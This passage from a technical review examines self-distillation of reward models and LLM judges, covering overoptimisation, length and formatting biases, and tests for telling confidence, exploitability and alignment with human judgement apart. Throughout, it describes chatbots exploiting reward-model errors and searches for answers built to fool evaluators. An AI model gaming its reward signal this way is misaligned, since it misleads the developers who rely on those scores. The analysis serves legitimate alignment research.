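With a strong penalty, the three were nearly equal. A weak penalty let the chatbot move further, and its quality collapsed unless the five reward models came from different pretraining runs.

Reward models from different pretraining runs still shared some errors. Every model in the group gave higher scores to lists and longer summaries, so after training the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. The larger reward model used to score the results had been trained on the same preference data, and it missed some of the damage. A language model not trained on those data found more cases in which further training made answers worse.

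None of these reward models was distilled from another. A self-distilled student would usually share its teacher's pretraining run, preference data and labels, so it would probably confirm even more of its teacher's false gains than the 89% that reward models from the same run confirmed. If so, agreement between student and teacher would be weak evidence that an answer is good.

Disagreement between the student and its teacher might still be useful, since students do differ from their teachers. But if the differences follow the ridge regression pattern, they mostly affect features that vary little, and both models would still score long answers too highly. An independent control would probably be a better check than the student, and a reward model from another pretraining run would probably be better still.

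### Learning from scores or from written feedback

The kind of label also affects how well a distilled reward model holds up under optimisation. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short stories. The proxy reward model began as a copy of the same model, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert by writing a critique of each story and scoring it. One version of the proxy learned to reproduce both the critique and the score, while another learned to predict only the score. Both versions trained on 20,000 graded stories at the start and 10,000 more at each update.

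The chatbot overoptimised against the score-only proxy within 200 training steps of each update. With the full-critique proxy, training continued for 800 steps between updates and eventually matched the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. A third proxy, trained on the critiques without the scores, did as well as a full-critique proxy trained on the same amount of data.

Ye and Benton explain why a proxy can fail so suddenly. To a first approximation, each training step changes the expert's average score in proportion to the covariance between the proxy's and the expert's scores on the chatbot's current answers to each prompt. When that covariance reaches zero, the chatbot stops improving, however high the proxy's scores go. Each update restored the score-only proxy's agreement with the expert, but that agreement fell sharply as the stories changed again.

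Better labels may explain only part of the difference, because the full-critique proxy also wrote a critique before giving its score, while the score-only proxy gave a score directly. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Copying written reasoning doesn't always help much. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 64.7%, whereas reinforcement learning on verdicts raised it to 83.2%.

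A scoring model distilled into itself is closer to the fragile version, since it has only numbers to copy and no stronger expert grades new stories at every update. A judge could copy its own critiques, but these would add no new information. When Ye and Benton gave the proxy the expert's grading instructions but no feedback, training against it achieved only 8% of the possible improvement.

### Fresh labels or the model's own

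Developers can also respond to overoptimisation by collecting new preferences on the chatbot's latest answers, retraining the reward model and starting again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated this cycle four times. In each round, a gold evaluator with 7 billion parameters provided new preference labels for 1,000 prompts. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters.

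In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the chatbot from its original weights each round also helped, because a chatbot that had already overoptimised was hard to repair.

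The gold labels matter because they can contradict the reward model. Suppose the chatbot has found a bad answer that the reward model scores 3 but whose true score is −1, and a decent answer scores 1 on both scales. The gold evaluator ranks the decent answer higher, so the new label corrects the error. If the reward model labels the pair itself, it gives the bad answer an 88% probability of being better. That label passes an 80% confidence filter, and the student learns the error again from the answers that exploited it.

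Self-labelling might still be harmless while optimisation is mild. Pace and colleagues found that their reward model's choices kept improving over repeated rounds, but they sampled at most 64 answers per prompt, so the chatbot's answers stayed close to the original ones. The danger should grow as the answers move further from the originals, which is also when fresh labels help most. Wolf and colleagues did not test self-labelling, so this contrast is an inference from their results.

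### Distilling several reward models at once

A student model distilled from several reward models can learn from the differences between them. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) distilled reward models directly into a chatbot that summarised Reddit posts. They trained it to make the ratio of its probabilities for two summaries match the gap between the summaries' reward scores.

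In the version with several teachers, the researchers trained five reward models on data in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. For each batch of examples, the chatbot matched whichever reward model was closest to its current behaviour, and a penalty kept it near its original state. In theory, this pessimistic objective maximises the smallest improvement measured by any of the five reward models, so the chatbot gains little from an answer that only one of them overrates.

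The judge of quality was another reward model, which scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. When the training data instead favoured shorter summaries, five teachers generally did best, and distilling a single reward model also beat training directly on the preference labels. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the training pairs, a single teacher did best. On dialogue data without an added bias, five teachers hardly helped. The chatbot's answers beat those of its original version 65.8% of the time with five teachers, 65.6% with one and 64.2% with direct training.

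Fisch and colleagues found that, when the training data favoured short summaries, the closest reward model was often one that had learned the opposite preference. The method therefore depended on teachers with different biases, which the researchers could build because they knew in advance that the bias concerned length. They saw no gain from a group made up of one reward model at different stages of its training. A teacher and its self-distilled student are probably more like that group than like five models with different biases, so combining their scores may add little protection.

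## When the teacher copy is shown extra information

Self-distillation adds new judgement only if it comes from outside the model. A newer form gets it from text added to the teacher copy's prompt, such as an annotator's reason for a choice, a worked solution or a list of criteria. The method suits judges best, because a scoring model would pass on only one number per answer.

### One model in two roles

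Suppose an annotator preferred answer B because answer A's code fails on an empty list. The student sees the question and both answers and writes a judgement. The developer then runs the same judgement through the teacher, whose prompt also includes the annotator's reason. The teacher writes nothing. At each position it gives probabilities for the next word, given the words the student has already written, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The loss at each position is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

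loss = Σ S(w) · log(S(w)/T(w))

S(w) and T(w) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the word w. Suppose the next word in the judgement names a criterion. The student gives "completeness" 60% and "accuracy" 40%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The loss is 0.38, and training shifts the student towards "accuracy". If the two copies had the same weights and the same prompt, the loss would be zero at every word.

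Training with this loss pushes the student much harder to drop words the teacher gives little probability than to keep every likely one. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between "accuracy" and "correctness". A student that always writes "accuracy" has a loss of only 0.69. If the teacher instead gives "correctness" zero probability, a student that splits its probability evenly between the two words has an infinite loss.

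Outcome-based reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, also trains a judge on its own text, but it gives each judgement a single reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human's and 0 if it doesn't. Every word in the judgement gets the same credit, including the words where the judge chose the wrong criterion.

### Training a judge on annotators' reasons

Hong and colleagues compared the two approaches on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which annotators explain their choices. They trained judges with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and tested them on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The table shows the larger judge's percentage accuracy. "Masked" self-distillation leaves some words out of the loss.

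| Test | Reinforcement learning | Plain self-distillation | Masked self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.00 | 86.26 | 85.66 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 79.68 | 76.56 | 80.07 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.44 | 87.33 | 88.44 |
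| Average of both benchmarks | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |

The first three rows are subjective categories, where results depend heavily on which criteria the judge picks. Self-distillation beat reinforcement learning by 2 to 9 points in these categories at both model sizes. The larger judge did worse in some other categories, and under the plain method its gains and losses cancelled out. Its loss in mathematics amounts to 11 of 183 questions, which is smaller than it looks. For the smaller judge, plain self-distillation scored higher overall than reinforcement learning, with 77.70% against 76.14%.

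The judge trained by reinforcement learning never saw the annotators' reasons, so we can't tell how much of self-distillation's advantage came from the method and how much from the extra information. Another method that used the reasons might have done as well. The results also depended on the kind of text used. When Hong and colleagues replaced the reasons with criteria written by Claude Opus 4.8, which were nearly eight times as long, the smaller judge's average under plain self-distillation fell to 75.61%, slightly below reinforcement learning. They suggest that the longer lists included criteria that had little to do with the annotator's choice.

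An annotator's reason can add information that the label lacks. For example, if longer answers are nearly always more thorough, labels alone barely show which quality matters, but an annotator who writes that an answer covers more cases identifies thoroughness. However, the loss doesn't include the human verdict itself, so nothing corrects a vague or mistaken reason. People may also misreport why they chose an answer, as Wu's experiment with switched answers showed.

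### Sharpening and spreading

To see how the reasons changed the teacher's predictions, Hong and colleagues measured the entropy of both copies' predictions at each position. Entropy is zero when one word is certain and grows as probability spreads over more words. They call it sharpening when the reason makes the teacher's entropy lower than the student's. In one case, an annotator had written "correctly includes", and the teacher gave "Correctness" a 97% chance of being the next criterion, while the student's probability was spread over several criteria.

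The reverse is called spreading. When judging a story, the student gave "Originality" an 83% chance, but the annotator had cared about verifiable facts. The teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

The words that name and define criteria made up 17% of the judgements but accounted for 44% of the loss, so much of the training signal fell where the reasons were most relevant. The signal doesn't always fall there. In mathematics, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* found that a few stylistic words could dominate it, and the researchers had to cap how much each word contributed.

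Hong and colleagues suspected that sharpening teaches a judge to memorise one expression, while spreading keeps several relevant criteria open. They therefore dropped the 70% of positions with the highest sharpening from each judgement's loss, which raised the larger judge's average from 80.17% to 82.50%. Dropping a random 70% gave 79.55%, and dropping the 70% at the opposite end gave 79.23%, so it mattered which positions they removed. The result is tentative, because dropping 30% or 50% gained only about half a point, and each setting seems to rest on a single training run.

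The plain method also left the judge with a narrower range of criteria. Hong and colleagues collected the criteria from 900 judgements by each judge and grouped those with similar meanings. The masked judge used between 4 and 26 more groups than the plain one, depending on how similar criteria had to be to share a group. A judge that relies on a few familiar criteria could miss the one that matters most for an unusual pair.

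In a test closer to practical use, another language model wrote eight answers to each creative-writing prompt, and each judge picked one through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the picks with reference answers. The picks won at a rate of 0.556 for the judge trained by reinforcement learning, 0.612 for the plain self-distilled judge and 0.632 for the masked one. Picking the best of eight shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most 1.2, which is probably too little to reveal overoptimisation.

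Hong and colleagues measured none of the four flaws directly. They report no tests of the judges' confidence, their preference for length itself, or their response to answers built to fool them. They also did not corrupt any labels or reasons to see how errors spread. RM-Bench does vary style, but the results by subject don't show how the judges did on its hard pairs.

Accuracy may also miss much of what extra information improves. The judges in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* list criteria, pick a winner on each and then give an overall verdict. During training, a teacher copy sees a reference list of criteria. Removing this teacher lowered verdict accuracy only from 76.7% to 76.2%, but it cut a measure of how well the judge's reasoning matched human feedback from 35.3 to 28.8. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised the starting judge's verdict accuracy from 72.8% to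 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on single criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%.

### Specialist teachers grown from one model

The teacher's weights can also contain extra information. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model as specialist judges of mathematics, code and safety. A fourth copy, the student, started from the original weights and wrote judgements in all three fields. For each judgement, the specialist in that field supplied the target probabilities. The specialists also received criteria for their field, such as checking each step of a derivation.

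In strict self-distillation, a student learns only from one teacher's judgements. Here, three teachers had each learned from about 25,000 preference pairs in a different field, and the student learned from those labels only through the teachers. The shared starting weights are still a concern because, in the subliminal learning experiments, traits passed most readily between copies of the same pretrained model.

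The table shows average accuracy over 16 tests for two starting models.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| One judge, reinforcement learning on all three fields | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Student of the three specialists | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Specialists, each tested in its own field | 77.4% | 75.1% |

The student clearly beat a single judge trained on everything at once. It also beat its own teachers with one starting model but not with the other. Su and colleagues credit the first result to skills that carry over between fields, and most of that gain was in safety. But with Qwen2.5, the student scored 56.0% on one safety test and the specialist scored 65.2%, so the carry-over is at best unreliable.

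Training any judge with a word-by-word loss gives long judgements more influence. In their experiments, 63% of the student's text came from mathematics and 15% from safety. Without a correction for this, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety.

Showing criteria to the specialists raised the student's accuracy by 1.7 points. It also lengthened the student's average judgement from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, apparently because the criteria required more checking.

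### Losing the words for doubt

A worked solution tends to have the opposite effect. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a reasoning model 100 mathematics problems with and without a full solution in its prompt. Without the solution, the model averaged 13,054 tokens per problem, including 182.5 words of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe". With it, the model averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 words of doubt. The rate of such words fell from 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens, so shorter responses explain only part of the drop.

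Words of doubt often mark the places where a model corrects its own mistakes. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little use for them, but the student needs them. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the solutions in its prompt. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When it was trained instead on 800 correct answers it had written unaided, it scored 51.0%. Word-by-word self-distillation with full solutions cut the AIME score by roughly 40%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it slightly.

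Kim and colleagues also penalised words of doubt during reinforcement learning and reproduced part of the decline, which suggests that losing these words causes some of it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 50.0% to 30.0%, after fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning with expressions of doubt suppressed.

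Self-distillation still did well on chemistry questions, which were of only six main types, and it learned quickly from up to 128 mathematics problems. With 512 problems, it fell behind reinforcement learning even on the training problems. A general-purpose judge meets a very wide range of questions, so it may be closer to the cases where self-distillation did harm.

Hong and colleagues' judges are less exposed for two reasons. An annotator's sentence reveals much less than a full solution, and in Kim and colleagues' tests, a solution without its reasoning suppressed far less doubt. Hong and colleagues also used models that don't reason at great length. Even so, the larger judge's losses in mathematics and code are what one would expect if it had stopped checking its work, though nobody counted its words of doubt. Its teacher's weights also followed the student's during training. Kim and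 colleagues found that updating the teacher this way worsened the decline, because each more confident student shaped the next teacher, but their teacher followed the student five times as fast.

A student can also copy certainty that it has no grounds for. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a teacher with the answer in its prompt has grounds for confidence that the student lacks. In all eight of the paper's comparisons, self-distillation raised the model's average stated confidence, in one case from 90% to 97%, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank. The risk may be greater for a judge, because an annotator's reason usually reveals the verdict. A teacher shown that reason will be nearly certain of its final "A" or "B", even on pairs that annotators disagree about.

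### Why the range of answers narrows

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied teachers that see an example of a correct solution, often one of the student's own. They derived where training ideally ends:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(average of log(T/S) / (1 + β))

S is the original model's probability for a solution, and T is its probability after seeing an example. The average is over the possible examples, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so two correct methods keep their original proportions. But self-distillation favours whichever method resembles the examples, and most of them show the method that was already common.

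Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by either of two equally good methods, using X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. Suppose also that showing the model an example of one method multiplies the odds that it uses that method by ten. With no penalty, the formula raises X's share to 70%. Repeating the process with the new model as teacher raises it to 86%.

The experiments agree with the theory. On questions from four sciences, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 69.1% of the time after self-distillation and 62.0% after reinforcement learning. With 16 attempts per question, it found the right answer at least once on 75.5% of questions after self-distillation and 84.0% after reinforcement learning. In a path-finding task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues supplied varied solutions from outside, but the student's own solutions still varied little. Randomness in wording was a poor guide to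 the variety of solutions, since the self-distilled model chose its words less predictably on the science questions than the model trained by reinforcement learning.

The formula also implies that a student judge exaggerates the majority view more when its teacher is more certain. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, so the student should be 60% sure of A, and the teacher is 99% sure of whichever answer the annotator's reason supports. If we ignore the text before the verdict, the formula averages the teacher's log-odds, and the student ends up 71% sure of A. If the teacher is 99.9% sure, the student ends up 80% sure.

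A judge has to produce only one verdict per pair, so losing alternative ways of reasoning may do less harm than it does in problem-solving. The harm should appear when developers run a judge several times and treat disagreement as a warning, as the agreement filters in *ConsistRM* and *GRAM-R²* do. A judge with a narrower range of reasoning would give the same verdict more often, whether or not it was right.

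### Weaker gains on replication

It is also unclear whether the extra text causes the gains. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* revisited a coding result that came from training and testing on the same problems. With separate test problems, self-distillation lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 2.6 to 4.9 points. When models were trained on one science, self-distillation lowered average accuracy in the other fields by 7 to 17 points, and reinforcement learning raised it slightly.

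On mathematics problems, the researchers replaced the teacher's reference solution with the solution to a different problem, or removed it. An 8-billion-parameter model that began at 63.1% reached 65.0% with the right solution, 65.1% with the wrong one and 65.3% with none. The student gained much more when it was tested with its extended reasoning mode off, but only if the teacher had used that mode. The student had learned the teacher's habit of reasoning at length, which doesn't depend on having a reference solution.

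The first objection does not apply to the results of Hong and colleagues, because their benchmarks were separate from their training data. Hong and colleagues also partly answer the second. When they gave the teacher a reason written for a different pair, its top choices at sharpened positions were less similar to the criteria behind the annotator's choice (0.65 on a scale where identical meanings score 1, compared with 0.71 for the right reason). So the content of a reason affects the teacher, but modestly. They did not train a judge on mismatched reasons, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on having the right ones.

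The replication also checked whether each method's updates pointed in the direction that would raise accuracy on new problems. Self-distillation's updates were almost identical across random seeds, but in the Qwen models they often pointed slightly the wrong way, so smooth, repeatable training is weak evidence that a judge is improving.

It may be possible to spot a poor teacher before training starts. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) tested whether an informed teacher gives higher probabilities to correct solutions than to incorrect ones. On the 2025 AIME the teacher did barely better than chance, and every version of self-distillation tried there did worse than reinforcement learning. On biology questions the teacher separated the two better, and training succeeded. A judge's teacher would probably pass this test easily, since the annotator's reason tends to reveal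 the correct verdict, but it could do so without being any better at telling sound reasoning from a poor argument for the right answer.

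## Measurements that would tell the three outcomes apart

A self-distilled reward model could end up more confident, more exploitable or closer to human judgement, and the usual checks can't distinguish these outcomes. Benchmark accuracy stays the same if every score gap doubles, and it may barely change if the model swaps one set of mistakes for another. Separating the outcomes requires training several models for comparison and taking about half a dozen measurements, most of which researchers already use on other evaluators.

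### Why accuracy and agreement can't settle it

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a CIFAR-100 image classifier into a network of the same design. As they added more computer-generated pictures to the student's training data, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate. At first the student was more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because the two disagreed. On handwritten digits, an easier task, another student reached over 99% agreement and gained no accuracy. High agreement means the student has kept most of the teacher's flaws. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the student may have lost old flaws, gained new ones, or both.

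Evaluators with the same accuracy can also respond very differently to irrelevant changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, had vision-language models score videos of robots on a five-point scale and reworded the robot's instructions without changing their meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, 0.97 points. But under one kind of rewording, Gemini rated the same video both a failure and a success in 61% of cases, compared with 16% for Claude. When each model chose among 20 attempts at a task, Gemini's choices fell 1.33 points short of the best attempt, compared with 0.58 for Claude's and 1.40 for random choices.

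A well-calibrated model can still be swayed by irrelevant cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. On general user questions, D1 was better calibrated than Solar Decide, with a calibration error of 0.07 compared with 0.25. Yet irrelevant cues changed about 12% of D1's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 8% of Solar Decide's. Among text reward models, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that better calibration tends to go with higher accuracy, but the correlation is imperfect.

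Splitting a benchmark's results by whether the better answer is longer or shorter is an easy improvement. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, the reward model FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For GRM, a smaller model, the figures were 89.9% and 89.3%. Their overall scores differed by only 2.3 points. A third model, with 70 billion parameters, scored highest on both benchmarks in the paper, but chatbots trained on its preferences often did worse than chatbots trained on those of small, bias-corrected reward models.

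### Four kinds of model

A fair comparison needs the teacher, its self-distilled student, an independent control and a model retrained with fresh human labels. All four should start from the same pretrained weights and train on the same pairs for the same number of steps.

The control needs a new random seed. If the control beats the teacher by as much as the student does, the student's gain does not come from distillation. The control also shows how many of the teacher's mistakes a model trained on the same data would make without distillation.

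New annotators judge the same pairs to produce the fresh labels. If an error persists in a model trained on these labels, it probably comes from a taste that raters share, the pretrained network or the choice of pairs, rather than from chance mistakes in the original labels. This model also shows how much new human judgement would have achieved with the same amount of training.

Measuring agreement with the teacher requires a separate control, because accurate models agree with each other whenever they are both right. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%, although neither learned from it. They therefore also train a student on a different teacher and measure how often it agrees with the original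 teacher. Only agreement above that level is evidence that a student copied the original teacher.

Repeating the experiment over several seeds also supplies most of these controls. With eight teachers and eight students, each student has the other seven teachers as independent controls and the other seven students as the comparison that Stanton and colleagues recommend. Eight seeds is about the minimum for detecting a small gain. *Helping or Herding?* reports standard deviations in accuracy between seeds of up to one percentage point. With a standard deviation that large, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the average of eight such differences has a standard error of 0.5, so a one-point gain would be only two standard errors from zero.

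### Confidence before and after refitting

A change in confidence is harmless if a single temperature can undo it. To test this, a developer would fit one temperature to each of the four models on half of a benchmark, then compare their calibration error and log loss on the other half. A single temperature cannot correct any difference from the teacher that remains. *WildReward* (2026) uses a similar procedure, fitting a scale and a shift to a reward model's score gaps on half of a benchmark and measuring calibration error on the other half.

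Every model should get the same labelled pairs for refitting, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparisons, because extra labels would give a model an unfair advantage. It also makes sense to apply the fitted temperature, unchanged, to answers from a chatbot in training, where their calibrated evaluator became overconfident.

### Changing only the length or the format

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) has a language model rewrite each answer to change a single attribute, such as length, then measures how the reward model's score changes. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also be more thorough.

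Rewriting an answer to change its length has side effects, such as correcting typos. Suppose extra length adds 0.4 points to a reward model's score and fixing typos adds 0.3. A short answer with typos scores 1.0. The longer rewrite also fixes the typos and scores 1.7, so length appears to add 0.7. If the original is instead a long answer with typos that scores 1.4, the shorter rewrite fixes them and scores 1.3, so length appears to add only 0.1.

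Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the short answer into a long one and then back into a short one. The second rewrite scores 1.3 because the typos are still gone. The difference between the two rewrites' scores is 1.7 − 1.3 = 0.4, the correct value. They prove that the method is right on average if the side effects add to the score and don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.

The assumption about direction may fail for simple rewrites. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model rated such rewrites 9.4 out of 10 when they added an attribute but 8.0 when they removed one. A more careful rewriting method scored 9.6 for adding and 9.3 for removing. Using the same rewrites for all four models helps, but it doesn't remove the problem if typos affect the student's scores more than the teacher's.

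The size of the score change also depends on the scale of the model's scores, so the developer should divide the effect of padding by the effect of a real improvement, such as correcting a factual error. In the ridge regression example, this kind of ratio rose even though both weights fell.

### Verdicts that flip and biased answers that win

Counting changed verdicts is a useful complement because the count doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) take two answers of equal quality and add a feature such as rich formatting to one of them. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change, and the bias win rate is the share of pairs in which the altered answer wins.

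The flip rate and the bias win rate can each mislead without the other. When Huang and colleagues added rich formatting, a 13-billion-parameter judge changed only 1.8% of its verdicts (the flip rate), which makes it look robust to formatting. Yet the formatted answer won 89.6% of the time (the bias win rate), which makes the judge look strongly biased towards formatting. The same judge changed 94% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, so it was probably choosing by position and largely ignoring the content.

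Huang and colleagues treat a lower bias win rate as better, even though a judge that almost always rejects the longer of two equally good answers is also biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids this problem with a signed score, the share of wins for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no preference.

Judges can also change their verdicts when they are given the same prompt again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on another. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the changes caused by repetition alone. A scoring model normally gives an answer the same score every time, so it hardly needs this correction.

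It also matters which answer contains the cue. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse answer, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but when they added it to the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. These models were penalising citations, which would have looked like good judgement in a test that added citations only to worse answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts only the correct verdicts that become wrong, which is a good measure of harm as long as the cue appears on both kinds of answer.

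Flip rates have two other weaknesses. First, they fall as accuracy rises. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) changed the order of options in multiple-choice questions and found a rank correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and flip rate, even where accuracy placed no mathematical limit on flips. A student that flips less than its teacher may therefore just be more accurate, so the best comparison is with a control of similar accuracy. Second, flip rates miss changes that don't reverse a verdict but would still affect reinforcement learning. For four of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points without a flip on 19% to 24% of prompts.

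### Errors that the student shares with its teacher

Two models can fail on the same pairs just because those pairs are hard. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4%. But if half the pairs are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 35% error rate, both would be wrong on 6.25% even if their errors were unrelated within each half.

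Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, correct for this. They estimate the difficulty of each question from the error rate of all the other models, then calculate

excess = average of (B − p₁·p₂)

B is 1 if both models are wrong and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of being wrong on questions of that difficulty. Joint failures on easy questions count for more, because difficulty doesn't explain them. Kuai and colleagues simulate many pairs of unrelated models with the same error rates to judge whether an excess of joint failures could be due to chance.

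The correction mattered in a test of 18 language models, which examined whether judges were especially likely to approve wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own. The weighted excess had a rank correlation of 0.51 with this tendency, compared with 0.06 for the plain correlation between two models' errors. Without the extra weight on easy questions, the excess's rank correlation fell to 0.29. The paper's other measure, which counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, is uninformative for pairs of answers because each pair has only one possible wrong verdict.

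For self-distillation, the other teachers and students can supply the difficulty estimates. They learned from the same human labels, so a mistake caused by those labels will look like a hard pair and be removed from the measured overlap. The remaining overlap is specific to one teacher and its student. Detecting the mistakes that all the models share requires the padding test or the comparison with fresh labels.

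### Answers built to score well

To measure inherited weaknesses, a developer would search for bad answers that the teacher scores highly, then check how many the student and the controls also score highly. The search shouldn't rely on gradients, which distillation can hide. It also shouldn't require that another reward model score the answers low, because that would favour weaknesses that don't transfer.

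The developer should then run a new search against each model, using the same amount of searching for each, because more searching finds more flaws. In the robot experiments, the share of videos that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated a failure under one wording and a success under another rose from 12.5% with three rewordings to 29.0% with fifteen. If the answers that fooled the teacher rarely fool the student, but the new search succeeds as often against the student as against the teacher, the student has different weaknesses but not fewer.

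Best-of-n selection tests whether the weaknesses matter under ordinary optimisation. A gold evaluator scores the response each model picks as n grows, say from 1 to several thousand, which gives a curve of gold score against n. A student that is only more confident will have the same curve as its teacher. If the student's curve flattens or turns down earlier than the controls' curves, the student is easier to exploit.

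A full reinforcement learning run tests more but needs more controls. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that some models improve even when the rewards are random, so they recommend comparing any result with one run on random rewards and another on known correct answers.

### The pattern each outcome would leave

The table shows what each outcome would look like on its own.

| Measurement on the student | Only more confident | More exploitable | Closer to human judgement |
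|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Same as teacher | Could go either way | Above control |
| Log loss after refitting the temperature | Same as teacher | Worse on a chatbot's new answers | Below control |
| Effect of padding, relative to a factual correction | Same as teacher | Usually larger | Smaller |
| Padded answer's win rate against an equal | Same as teacher | Usually further above 50% | Closer to 50% |
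| Errors shared with teacher, beyond difficulty | Nearly all | Often above control | Near control |
| Teacher's fooling answers | Nearly all work | Often work better than on control | Work no better than on control |
| New search for fooling answers | Succeeds as often as on teacher | Succeeds more often | Succeeds less often |
| Gold score as n grows | Same curve as teacher | Lower or earlier peak | Higher or later peak |

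The new search and the gold score test exploitability directly. A student could do badly on both because of weaknesses its teacher never had. The rows on shared errors and on answers that fooled the teacher would then look normal. Real students may also show a mixture of outcomes, such as lower log loss on ordinary pairs but an earlier peak under selection.

In this invented example, accuracy improves but the student gets worse. The test set has 1,000 pairs, and the better answer is longer in 600 of them. Each column is an average over several seeds.

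| Invented results | Teacher | Control | Fresh labels | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the better answer is longer | 85% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the better answer is shorter | 70% | 71% | 73% | 65% |
| Score change from padding | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Score change from a factual correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Padded answer's win rate against an equal | 66% | 66% | 66% | 73% |
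| Errors shared with the teacher | – | 120 | 105 | 160 |
| Shared errors that difficulty predicts | – | 115 | 104 | 115 |
| Gain in gold score, best of 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Gain in gold score, best of 256 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.20 |

The student is a point more accurate than its teacher, but so is the control, so distillation does not explain the gain. The student gained 30 correct verdicts on pairs where the better answer was longer and lost 20 where it was shorter. Padding now raises the reward 67% as much as a factual correction does, up from 40%, and changing the temperature would not fix that ratio.

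The student also repeats 160 of the teacher's 210 mistakes, while the control repeats 120, about as many as difficulty predicts. Fresh labels raised accuracy but left the effect of padding at 0.40, which suggests that raters share a preference for length. The additional 0.20 in the student's padding effect came from retraining. A developer who tested only accuracy and best-of-4 selection would not have noticed any of this.

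### Ways the measurements can mislead

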